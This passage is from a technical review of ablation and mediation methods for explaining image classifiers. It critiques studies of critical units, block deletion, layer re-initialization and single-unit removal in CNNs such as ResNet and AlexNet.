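But Ahmad and colleagues report no control that masks the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer. Losing three or four channels in every layer might do a lot of damage whichever channels they are. If the critical masks reduced accuracy to 20% of its original level and random masks left it at 95%, the graphs would have identified units that matter far more than most. If random masks reduced it to 30%, most of the drop would be general damage. Without the control, we can't tell which is the case, or whether ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 depend more on their critical units or are simply easier to break.

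Even a comparison with randomly chosen units could be too weak, because the ranking favours units with large effects. These units are likely to be strongly active or have large weights, so removing them might hurt any class. A stricter test would use control units with similar activity, or mask the critical units for one class and measure accuracy on the other 999. The published curves cover only the class whose units were masked, so they don't show that the units are specific to that class. None of the experiments keeps the critical 7.6% and removes everything else, which would test whether those units are sufficient.

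If the percentages count all layers together, the size of the critical set also suggests that Ahmad and colleagues used a significance test that pools the variance over a layer, rather than one that uses each unit's own variance. ResNet18's last hidden layer has 512 channels, and the network averages each over the image after a ReLU, so nearly all the averages are positive on nearly every image. If the test used each unit's own variance, most of the channels with a positive weight to the class would pass, perhaps 200 or more. At most about 300 units in the whole network are critical, so that would leave no more than about 100 among the other 3,400, or 3%, when chance alone would give 2.5%.

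### Repair without retraining

Ahmad and colleagues propose masking the harmful units to repair a classifier without retraining it. They do this either by setting the units to zero or by cutting their connections to critical units in the next layer. They tried this on ten animal classes in the four ImageNet networks and report that it improves class prediction and corrects wrong predictions.

The text does not state the size of the gain, and it is hard to read from the plot. The horizontal axis has a percent sign but runs from 0 to 1, so the largest mask could be 1% of the harmful units or all of them. Accuracy is "normalized" on a scale whose marks end at 1.00. If 1.00 were the intact network's accuracy, any improvement would exceed it, so the scale probably uses some other reference, such as the best accuracy reached. The published version calls the neurons harmful, while the preprint calls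 the masked weights "irrelevant", although masking irrelevant weights should leave accuracy unchanged.

Higher accuracy on one class could again come at the expense of others, and adding a constant to that class's logit is a much simpler way to get it. If a photograph of a white wolf gets a logit of 10 for "white wolf" and 10.5 for "malamute", a breed of sled dog, adding 1 to every white wolf logit corrects the mistake. It also creates a new mistake on any malamute photograph with logits of 10 for "white wolf" and 10.8 for "malamute". Masking units because their absence raises the white wolf logit could have the same effect. The repair would be worth the trouble only if it raised accuracy on the class more than the constant does, with the same number of new mistakes on other classes.

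Masking is also difficult in practice, because the harmful units differ from class to class and someone using the classifier doesn't know in advance what a photograph shows. They would have to apply the white wolf mask to every image or use a second system to choose the mask.

### Scoring the heatmaps

Ahmad and colleagues also use the graphs to draw heatmaps of the parts of an image that matter for a prediction. For a critical channel k, they compute

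s_k = (1/J) Σ_j w_kj ∗ a_j,

where the sum covers only the J critical channels of the layer before. This is nearly the ordinary calculation of channel k, without the bias and the ReLU and with the other input channels left out. They combine the maps of the critical channels in the last convolutional layer and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In Ahmad and colleagues' examples, the heatmaps for correctly classified images highlight different parts of the object. On harder images, such as a goose that ResNet18 misclassifies as a house finch, the heatmap from the true class's graph highlights the distracting object, and they suggest this explains the mistake. The heat could also fall there simply because the last layer is most active there. Comparing heatmaps of the same image drawn from the graphs of several classes would help, because a heatmap that hardly changed would depend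 little on the class.

They compare the heatmaps with those of established methods on two standard scores. The local Lipschitz estimate measures stability. For an image x with heatmap s(x), it is

L(x) = max ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

taken over slightly altered copies x′ of the image. If the heatmap moves a distance of 2 when the image moves a distance of 10, the ratio is 0.2. Lower is better. Ahmad and colleagues made the copies by adding random noise, with ten draws per image, and found that their heatmaps had the lowest estimates and the least variation in every experiment.

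A good score doesn't show that a heatmap is correct, since a heatmap that is the same for every image has a Lipschitz estimate of zero, the best possible score. A heatmap can also score well because it is coarse. The last convolutional maps of ResNet18 are only 7 × 7 for a standard input, and averaging many of them smooths out noise. Several of the competing methods instead compute a value for every pixel from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that pixel. The baselines don't include Grad-CAM, the obvious coarse competitor, which combines the maps of a late convolutional layer using weights taken from the gradient. Dividing all of a heatmap's values by ten also divides its estimate by ten, so a fair comparison needs the same normalisation for every method.

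The other score, iterative removal of features (IROF), measures whether the hot regions affect the prediction. It splits the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and replaces them one at a time with their mean colour, starting with the patch with the highest average heat. After each step, it divides the probability of the class by its original value. The score is the area above the resulting curve, averaged over images, and higher is better. With three patches, a good heatmap might give ratios of 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which leaves 63% of the area above the curve. A poor one might give 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which leaves 33%.

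The published paper makes more modest claims here than the preprint. In the preprint, Ahmad and colleagues write that their method outperforms the others on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and is comparable to excitation backpropagation, an older method that passes a class signal down through the network. They add that their method's steadier scores indicate "better trustworthiness". The published version drops that phrase, calls the method "on par" with excitation backpropagation on those datasets, and describes all the methods as comparable on ImageNet. It still claims that their method is the only one to combine the highest stability and faithfulness, but on ImageNet that advantage comes from the Lipschitz estimate.

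Both versions also cite the IROF scores as evidence that ConvNeXt is more trustworthy than the other networks. But IROF depends on the network as well as the heatmap. Every method will tend to score higher on a network that loses confidence quickly when patches are removed, so a high score could be a sign of fragility.

Neither score tests the measured effects. The Lipschitz estimate doesn't use the logits, and IROF changes pixels rather than units. The heatmap formula also leaves out effect size, so once two units are in the graph, it treats an effect of −3 logits the same as one of −0.02. A graph could therefore contain many wrong units and still score well, as long as their channels were active on the object. One could check this by drawing heatmaps from the same number of random channels in the same layers. If those scored equally well, the search for critical units would not have improved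 the heatmaps.

### Running time

Ahmad and colleagues give the time needed to find one graph for one class, using 100 images and one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Network | Dataset | Time per class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 23 s |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 27 s |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 32 min 13 s |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 34 min 37 s |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 44 min 6 s |
| ResNet50V2 | ImageNet | 2 h 54 min 1 s |
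| ConvNeXt-tiny | ImageNet | 19 min 3 s |

At these speeds, computing graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 24 days for ResNet18 and about four months for ResNet50V2. Even for a single class, the 1,000 stability runs would have taken about 190 days of computing for the four networks together, so these runs presumably used fewer images, more graphics cards or only part of each network. ConvNeXt-tiny has more than twice as many weights as ResNet18 but took about half as long, which suggests that the algorithm tested fewer of its units.

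For MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ConvNeXt-tiny, Ahmad and colleagues saved time by skipping the 10% of weights in each layer whose norm (overall size) was close to the layer's mean. They argue that these weights are probably similar. But filters with the same norm can detect different things. For example, a 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges keeps the same norm when rotated 90 degrees, but then detects horizontal edges. The saving is also small. If the time is proportional to the number of weights tested, skipping them saved about 19 minutes on ResNet50V2, which would otherwise have taken about 3 hours 13 minutes.

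### Later criticism

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes two general problems with methods that remove a component and look for a change. First, these methods miss causes that back each other up, like the redundant units in the LeNet example. Second, B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. Algorithm 1 partly avoids the second problem because it measures every effect at the class logit instead of at the next unit. The problem still applies to the arrows in its graphs, because the algorithm cuts all of a unit's edges to critical units at once. A unit with arrows to 50 critical units may have its whole effect through one of them, and the graph would show all 50 arrows the same way.

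Canizales and colleagues raise a different objection, that the method of Ahmad and colleagues is one of several that locate the components behind a behaviour but "lack semantic meaning", because the results are in terms of neurons and other internal parts. A reader can't tell from a list of critical channels in ResNet18 whether the network recognises a wolf by its ears or by the snow. Ahmad and colleagues partly accept this, writing that their method is for expert users and isn't designed to extract abstractions that other people could interpret.

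But the names can be implausible. Canizales and colleagues get theirs by fitting a linear map between the classifier's internal representation and that of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations that covered the most images. The researchers treat such results as signs that a classifier relies on irrelevant features. They also suggest that the lower plausibility they found for VGG19, an older convolutional network, might come from the linear map and not from the network.

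## How an effect passes through later layers

The method of Ahmad and colleagues finds chains of critical units from the first convolutional layer to a class logit, but it does not measure how much of a unit's effect travels along each chain. One can measure this by removing a unit, holding a later component at the value it had in the intact network, and seeing how much of the effect remains.

### The mediated fraction

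The share of the effect that disappears is

mediated fraction = 1 − (effect with the later component frozen) / (effect without freezing).

In the small network with m = ReLU(3a − 2) and y = m + a, removing a lowers the logit by 6, or by 2 if m is frozen at its original value. The fraction of the effect mediated by m is therefore 1 − 2/6 = 2/3, and the other third passes through the skip connection.

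In a plain chain of layers, freezing any whole layer after the removed unit blocks the entire effect, so the fraction blocked is exactly 1 for any weights and any image. For a conv1 channel in LeNet, the fraction is 1 for conv2, fc1 and fc2, so it gives no way to tell which of those layers matters most.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*. Unlike a classifier, a variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input to a few numbers, ten in this case, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. The researchers trained 75 networks, using five designs, five datasets (four of tabular records and one of simple shapes) and three random starts. They changed a group of input features, measured how far the encoder's output moved, and repeated the measurement with each encoder layer frozen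 in turn. The mediated fraction was close to 1 for every design and dataset.

Roy and colleagues correctly attribute this to the structure of their encoders, which are plain chains of fully connected layers, but two of their other conclusions don't follow. Freezing a whole layer blocks the effect even in a strongly nonlinear chain, so they can't infer that their encoders are nearly linear from the fact that every fraction fell within the range from 0 to 1. Each layer of a plain convolutional network also depends only on the one before, so freezing every channel at every position gives 1, contrary to their suggestion that convolutional encoders avoid the problem because spatial structure lets some information flow out of sequence. A lower value would have to come from freezing only part of a layer or from a connection that goes around it.

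The reverse experiment has the same limitation. When Roy and colleagues replaced a whole layer's values with its values on another input, the encoder's output moved by about the same distance whichever layer they chose. When layers form a plain chain, the network computes exactly what it would for the other input from the replaced layer onwards, so the distance had to be the same for every layer.

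In a ResNet, the fraction depends on what one freezes. Let x be a residual block's input and f(x) the output of its filters. Freezing f(x) leaves the skip connection open, so the fraction measures how much of an earlier unit's effect passes through the block's filters. Freezing the sum x + f(x) blocks both paths, so the fraction is again 1.

The mediated fraction can also be below 0 or above 1. Suppose removing a unit would lower a logit by 3, but a later component responds by adding 2, so the logit falls by only 1. With that component frozen, the logit falls by 3, and the mediated fraction is 1 − 3/1 = −2. A negative value means the later component compensates for the loss. Roy and colleagues clamp their ratios to the range from 0 to 1, which would turn this −2 into 0, although they also count how often they clamp. The fraction can be very large when the total effect is close to zero, so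 it is safer to also report the total effect and the effect with the component frozen.

Averaging the fractions over images can give a different result from computing one fraction from the summed effects. For the small network's three images, with a = 2, 0.5 and 0, the fractions are 2/3, 0 and undefined, and the two defined values average 1/3. The effects sum to −6.5, or −2.5 with m frozen, which gives a fraction of 1 − 2.5/6.5, or about 0.62. The fraction from the sums is usually the better summary because it gives more weight to images where the unit has a large effect and cannot be distorted by images where it has almost none.

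### Freezing one channel at a time

When a single channel of a plain network is frozen, the rest of the layer can still change, so the mediated fraction can differ between channels. But the fractions for a layer's channels need not add up to 1. Suppose the logit is y = max(m₁, m₂), and removing an earlier unit lowers both channels from 4 to 0. The total effect is −4. If m₁ is frozen at 4, the logit stays at 4, so the mediated fraction for m₁ is 1. The same is true of m₂, so the two fractions add up to 2.

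If the logit is instead the smaller of the two, min(m₁, m₂), freezing one channel doesn't preserve it, because the other still falls to 0. Each channel then has a fraction of 0, although freezing both gives 1. A network can easily compute both functions for channels that are never negative, since max(m₁, m₂) = m₁ + ReLU(m₂ − m₁) and min(m₁, m₂) = m₁ − ReLU(m₁ − m₂). A channel may therefore be indispensable despite a fraction of 0, or have a fraction of 1 even though other channels could each preserve the score alone.

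The mediated fractions add up to 1 when the rest of the network only adds the channels together. In LeNet, each logit is a weighted sum of the 84 fc2 units. Suppose that removing an fc1 unit changes three fc2 units, which alter the logit for the digit 3 by −1, −0.6 and +0.4. The total effect is −1.2, and the mediated fractions are 0.83, 0.5 and −0.33, which add up to 1. One could use this method to put a number on every arrow from fc1 to fc2 in the graphs of Ahmad and colleagues. Freezing fc2 units takes no further runs, because the runs with and without the fc1 unit already give all the fc2 values. One layer earlier, where ReLUs follow, each channel needs its own run and the fractions may not add up to 1.

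### Several mediators at once

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when an exposure affects a disease through several intermediates. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, proposed a decomposition for this case. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, write it for J mediators as

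TE = DE + IE₁ + … + IE_J + IE_μ,

where TE is the total effect, DE the direct effect, IE_j the indirect effect through mediator j, and IE_μ a remainder.

The effects here are "interventional", meaning that each person gets a mediator level drawn at random from the levels found among people with another exposure. This draw replaces the level the person would have had under that exposure, which nobody can observe. The equivalent for a network is to draw a channel's value from its values over many images.

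Suppose that two channels respond to different views of a dog. On half of the images m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 0, and on the other half m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 4. The dog logit is max(m₁, m₂), which is always 4. Removing an earlier unit sets both channels to 0, so TE = −4 and DE = 0. Drawing the two channels independently from their original values gives the pairs (4, 4), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0) equally often, with a mean logit of 3. Setting m₁ to 0 while still drawing m₂ lowers the mean to 2, so IE₁ = −1. Setting m₂ to 0 as well lowers the mean to 0, so IE₂ = −2. The indirect effects add up to −3, which leaves a remainder of −1 because neither channel is active in a quarter of the random pairs, which never happens on the real images.

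With the effects taken in sequence like this, the remainder is zero if the channels vary independently across images. *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes*, an epidemiological study that uses the method, gives the same condition for its mediators, body mass index and depression. If one instead measures each indirect effect with the other channel at its original values, both effects are −1 and the remainder grows to −2. A remainder is therefore meaningful only with the order or reference values used to calculate it.

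For a trained classifier, drawing channel values at random from other images is usually worse than computing each channel's value on the same image with the earlier unit removed. Random draws also produce combinations, such as (4, 4) in the example, that the network may never produce itself.

Rountree and colleagues instead use the decomposition to train networks whose parts have additive effects. In one test, they freeze Inception-v3, a convolutional network fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species, and attach a new layer of 112 named attributes, such as a yellow belly, followed by a new output stage. During training, they penalise the new parts whenever the attributes' separate contributions don't add up to their joint contribution. No connection bypasses the attributes, so the direct effect is zero and the mediated fraction for all 112 together is 1 by construction. Any additivity comes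 from the training, so it is not evidence that the channels of an ordinary classifier have additive effects.

### Deleting blocks and layers

Researchers removed whole layers from image classifiers well before they described the results in terms of mediation. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from trained ResNets. If y_{i−1} is the input of block i, the block normally returns

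y_i = y_{i−1} + f_i(y_{i−1}),

and they changed this to y_i = y_{i−1}. This is an ablation of the block's filters with a replacement value of zero. The skip connection stays in place and the later blocks respond to the change, so the experiment measures a total effect, in this case on the error rate over all classes.

Their CIFAR-10 network had 110 layers in 54 blocks. Deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, except for the few that shrink the feature maps, where accuracy dropped modestly. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks behaved similarly on ImageNet. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG, a plain convolutional network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to chance.

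Veit and colleagues explain the contrast by counting paths. A signal can go through each block's filters or skip them, so a ResNet with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block closes half of the paths and leaves the other half open, while VGG has a single path through its layers. They compare the ResNet to an ensemble, a group of separate classifiers that vote, which gets worse only gradually as members drop out. In line with this, the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone it was about 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network, and with 20 gone, performance fell severely. Deleting 10 blocks leaves about one path in a thousand. (The paper gives one in a million, which is the figure for 20.)

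They also argue that the network relies mainly on short paths. If d of n blocks are gone, the share of paths through exactly x blocks that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. After 10 deletions from 54 blocks, 34% of the paths through 5 blocks survive, but only 1.5% of those through 17 blocks and 0.04% of those through 27, the average length. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient during training came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. When they trained a new network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active at each step, to favour such paths, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

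That experiment is good evidence that training does not need the long paths, but weaker evidence about how effects pass through the finished network, because the paths do not act independently. In a three-block network, the third block receives the sum of the input and both earlier blocks' outputs, and its ReLUs act on that sum. Deleting the first block can therefore change how the third block responds to the second block's output, even though the path between them is intact.

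The small effect of deleting one block could also mean either that the block contributes little or that it contributes a lot and later blocks compensate for its absence. The error rate would be the same in both cases, but a mediated fraction would distinguish them. If deleting a block lowers a logit by 0.1 when the later blocks respond, and also by 0.1 when their outputs are frozen, then little depended on the block. If the logit instead falls by 3 when their outputs are frozen, the later blocks normally compensate for nearly all of the loss.

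The VGG result doesn't show that every layer of a plain network is equally important either, because removing a layer also gives the next one mismatched channels. Nothing in training makes channel 5 of one VGG layer correspond to channel 5 of the next, so when Veit and colleagues removed a layer, the following layer received the expected 128 channels but with the wrong content in each. A ResNet's blocks all add to the same running total, so their channels do correspond, and the layer after a deleted block still gets roughly the input it learned to use. Replacing a VGG layer with something less disruptive gives a clearer idea of how much of the collapse comes from this mismatch.

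### Resetting layers to their initial weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, kept every layer in place but replaced the weights of one layer at a time. In a test they call re-initialization, they reset a layer of a trained network to the random weights it had before training and left the other layers unchanged. In a second test, re-randomization, they gave the layer new random weights from the same distribution. They did not retrain the network after either change. They call a layer "ambient" if performance barely drops and "critical" otherwise.

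In a small, fully connected network trained on MNIST, giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its initial weights did so only for the first layer, and the network tolerated the change in later layers. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, with sensitive early layers and robust late ones. Because the late VGG layers work well with their initial weights, the learning probably did not all happen there, yet deleting any layer from the similar network that Veit and colleagues tested ruined its performance. A layer's measured effect therefore depends on whether its weights are randomized, reset to their initial values, or removed with the layer.

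An ambient layer may still be necessary, since the network does worse with new random weights in that layer than with its initial ones. The other layers adapted during training to the particular random mixture that the initial weights produce, and new random weights produce a different one. Unlike ablation, which removes a layer's computation, re-initialization therefore measures only the effect of what the layer learned. A late layer might barely need training and still pass on everything the logits depend on.

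In the MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between a layer's robustness and how far its weights had moved in training, so small weight changes do not seem to explain why some layers are ambient.

ResNets had critical layers throughout the network, often in the first block of each stage, where the maps change size and the skip connection can't pass its input on unchanged. The other blocks were more robust. The table gives percentage error rates. The single-block results are averages over all blocks except the first in each stage. The last two columns are for networks trained from the start with all of those blocks either fixed at their initial weights or absent.

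| Network | Dataset | Intact | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 ± 1.4 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 ± 5.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet101 | CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.9 ± 0.5 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 32.8 | 33.8 ± 2.1 | 36.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 ± 0.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 ± 1.6 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

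Resetting a block increased error less in deeper networks and on the easier dataset. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation is larger than the average increase in error, so a few blocks probably account for much of the increase. On each dataset, the last column has the same value for all three depths because the networks differ only in the blocks that are missing.

On ImageNet, ResNet152 had a lower error rate with its extra blocks fixed at random weights (35.8%) than without them (41.5%), so even untrained blocks can help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such blocks are needed to maintain accuracy on ImageNet. That holds for the two deeper networks, but ResNet50 did worse with untrained blocks than with none.

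Layers that were robust to being reset one at a time were generally not robust to being reset together. In a five-layer version of the MNIST network, each layer after the first was robust alone, but resetting all of them at once did clear damage. Resetting every other layer did much less damage, and with a well-chosen group, Zhang and colleagues could reset up to about half of a network's layers. The number of ambient layers is therefore not the number that can be reset together, just as removing redundant units one by one does not show that all of them can be removed at once.

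The researchers trained most of these networks without batch normalization, which ordinary ResNets use to rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread, or weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Using both would have cut ResNet152's ImageNet error from about 32% to 23%. When the researchers repeated some of the tests with both, the contrast between layers remained pronounced.

### Later tests of the same ideas

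The work of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to replicating the block deletions. On CIFAR-10, residual blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial weights also tolerated new random ones, which fits Veit and colleagues' finding that such blocks can be deleted. But in smaller networks trained on ImageNet, such as ResNet18, many blocks with ordinary skip connections were sensitive to these changes. Veit and colleagues tested networks of 110 and 200 layers, so their result is a poor guide to how a ResNet18 would respond to losing a block.

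*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers indirect support for the ensemble view. A 14-layer network with ten parallel sets of filters in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% for an original 110-layer ResNet and 6.37% for an improved one, all with 1.7 million weights. This shows that a network with many short routes can perform about as well as a deep one. It does not show that the 110-layer network also relies on short routes, because the experiment removes nothing from that network. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) used re-initialization to compare agents trained on tasks of different difficulty, so it extends the method but does not check the results for classifiers.

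A more recent experiment shows that changing a single block's output can greatly reduce accuracy even when skip connections bypass that block. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a 12-block transformer, a different type of network that also has skip connections. It estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from brightness measurements and an image. Swapping in another galaxy's image reduced the accuracy score R² from 0.931 to −0.13. They then restored the original image and replaced only the first block's output with the output it had produced for the swapped image. R² fell to −0.11, about 98% of the full drop. No other block had such an effect alone.

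This experiment measures how a change of image passes through a block, whereas block deletion measures the effect of removing the block's contribution on the same image. The results can differ, and the network in this experiment is not a convolutional classifier. Still, the experiment clearly shows that residual connections don't always spread an effect over many blocks.

### Changing the image and recording each layer

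*Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) introduces TRACER, a method that also follows the effect of a changed image through a network. TRACER replaces parts of the image with a fixed baseline value and records the output of every layer. It then merges neighbouring layers into groups if their outputs are similar enough, as measured by centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when the same pairs of images have similar outputs in both layers. In an AlexNet (an early convolutional classifier) trained on MNIST, it reduced eight layer outputs to four groups arranged in a chain.

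For each group g_i, the method converts the outputs to positive numbers that add up to 1 with a softmax, as a classifier does with its logits. Call the result P_i(x) for the original image and P_i(x′) for the masked one. The "average causal effect" is

ACE_i = E[ |P_i(x) − P_i(x′)| · KL( P_i(x′) ‖ P_i(x) ) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero if they are equal.

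Reddy and colleagues use the same name for the change in a network's final output when an input feature changes. TRACER instead measures the response of a group inside the network. An ablation effect differs from TRACER's effect because the researcher changes a component rather than the image, and measures a class score rather than the component's own output.

These differences can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that masking part of an image changes a group's two outputs from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The divergence is about 1.5, which is large, but if the next layer only adds the two outputs, the sum is 2 in both cases and the class score doesn't change. A group can also have a TRACER effect of zero because masking leaves its output unchanged, even though removing the group would destroy the prediction. The effect is also zero if masking raises every output in a group by 3, because the softmax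 then gives the same normalised values.

The measure also cannot show whether a group's response raises or lowers the score of the correct class, because both factors in the formula are zero or positive. Diallo and colleagues nevertheless write that it captures the direction of an effect as well as its size.

The chain of four groups in AlexNet is also not much of a finding, because AlexNet is a plain sequence of layers and the method links neighbouring groups by definition. The method links distant groups only if some of their layers have similar enough outputs, so an effect may still pass between groups that have no link. Copying a whole group's response to the masked image into a run on the original image would not improve the graph, because in a plain chain every group would then account for the entire change.

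Diallo and colleagues also used the groups to design smaller versions of AlexNet. The smallest reduced the number of weights from 11.7 million to 60,000 and accuracy on MNIST from 99.64% to 99.48%. This shows that AlexNet is far larger than MNIST requires. But LeNet also has about 60,000 weights and classifies about 99% of MNIST correctly, so a small network's success is not evidence that the layers it lacks had no effect in the larger one. Testing that would require removing those layers from the trained AlexNet and, without retraining it, measuring the change in its logits.

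## Removing single units: overall accuracy against accuracy on one class

Large image classifiers usually lose almost no overall accuracy when one channel is removed. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disagreed about what this implies. Many had tried to explain networks through units that respond strongly to one kind of image, such as bedrooms. If removing such a unit does no more damage than removing any other, those explanations could be misleading.

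### Class selectivity and test loss

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit favours one class with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max).

μ_max is the unit's mean activity on images of the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activity on all other classes. A channel's activity on an image is its average over all positions in the map. After a ReLU, the index runs from 0, when the unit is equally active on every class, to 1, when it is active on only one. A channel with a mean of 4 on bedrooms and 0.2 on every other class has an index of (4 − 0.2)/(4 + 0.2), or 0.90.

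In a network with many classes, the index hardly distinguishes a unit that responds to one class from one that responds to several. If the same channel also has a mean of 4 on five other classes, such as hotel rooms, its index in a 365-class network is still 0.88. In a ten-class network, a unit equally active on six classes would have an index of only 0.27. The index also does not depend on the size of a unit's output or on its outgoing weights. Dividing a channel's values by 100 leaves its index unchanged, but removing the channel would then usually have a much smaller effect.

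Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They set the output of one unit at a time to zero and recorded the change in test loss. For a channel, this meant zeroing every position. The loss on an image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. They then computed the rank correlation between each unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it, which is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage and −1 if it always does less.

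The correlation between a unit's class selectivity and its importance was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing other channels. The researchers concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of importance and may even be harmful.

The first conclusion has better support than the second. In the convolutional networks, selectivity increased with depth, while removing units did more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer of the CIFAR-10 network separately and found that most of the negative correlation came from early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. A negative correlation also means only that the network depends less on its selective units.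 Showing that these units are harmful would require evidence that removing them improves performance.

### Losses on particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals and also measured accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They removed each unit by setting its weights and bias to zero.

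Unit 115 in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no removal in the three convolutional layers tested lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

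Picking the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, because some classes will lose accuracy by chance. Suppose that removing a unit changes the outcome on a random 5% of images, correcting as many errors as it introduces. With the 200 validation images per class that Zhou and colleagues used for Places, the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the worst of 365 classes would lose almost 5 points by chance. Losses of 15 or 23 points are far too large to be explained this way. On ImageNet, with 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, the worst class would lose about 10 points by chance, so a loss of the same size is weaker evidence of a real effect.

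A control experiment deals with this problem more directly. Zhou and colleagues compared units with random directions in a layer, where a direction is a weighted combination of all the channels. If a is the list of channel values and r a random list of weights whose squares add up to 1, removing the direction r gives

a′ = a − (r · a) r.

Removing a direction r that has a weight of 1 for one channel and 0 for the rest is the same as removing that channel. As a control, they drew a full set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are channels, and removed them one at a time. The squared values along these directions have the same total as the squared channel values, so removing a direction takes away as much of the layer's activity, on average, as removing a unit. Yet removing units caused larger losses on the worst-hit class, both in AlexNet's conv5 and in the last stage of ResNet18.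 Chance affects the choice of worst class for both units and directions, so this comparison is better evidence of specialised units than any single example.

Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues would expect, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both losses.

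The relation between a unit's class selectivity and the class its removal hurts most carries over, to some extent, to new training runs. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets from different random starts and fitted a simple model on three of them to predict which class each conv5 unit's removal would hurt most. On the other two networks, the model predicted the class correctly for 38% of units using class selectivity alone, and for 39% using a combination of measures. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. Some of the model's errors may be near misses, such as predicting "bedroom" for a unit that matters slightly more for youth hostels.

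### What the average hides

If all classes have the same number of images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A 30-point loss on one of 365 classes therefore lowers overall accuracy by 30/365, or about 0.08 points. With 200 images per class, that is 60 more mistakes among 73,000 images. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same loss would lower overall accuracy by 0.03 points.

Removing the bed unit lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 73 points added up over the 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these, leaving a net loss of about 35 points, or 0.1 per class, for the other 363.

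Averaging over all images also limits how much removing a selective unit can lower overall accuracy. A unit with a selectivity of exactly 1 outputs zero on every image outside its own class, so setting it to zero changes nothing on those images. Overall accuracy can therefore fall by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points, even if the network goes from classifying every image in that class correctly to getting them all wrong. A unit that is active on all classes has no such limit. This biases overall accuracy somewhat toward showing smaller effects for selective units, and test loss has the same bias because it is also an average over images.

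Averaging over classes reconciles the ImageNet result of Morcos and colleagues with the large class effects in AlexNet, but it explains their CIFAR-10 result less well. With ten classes, a 30-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by 3 points, which is hard to overlook. Yet they found the strongest negative correlation on CIFAR-10. The differences between early and late layers probably explain more of that result than the averaging does.

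The two groups also trained their networks differently. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks and found that it made channels less selective, while Zhou and colleagues did not use it in their main AlexNet. When Zhou and colleagues added it, removing a unit caused smaller losses on the worst-hit class. For conv5 units, those losses shrank more when the network was trained with random halves of that layer's channels switched off (channel dropout). Channel dropout also lowered overall accuracy by 2% and made units in the layer before, conv4, matter more to particular classes. The training method therefore partly determines how much a class depends on one unit.

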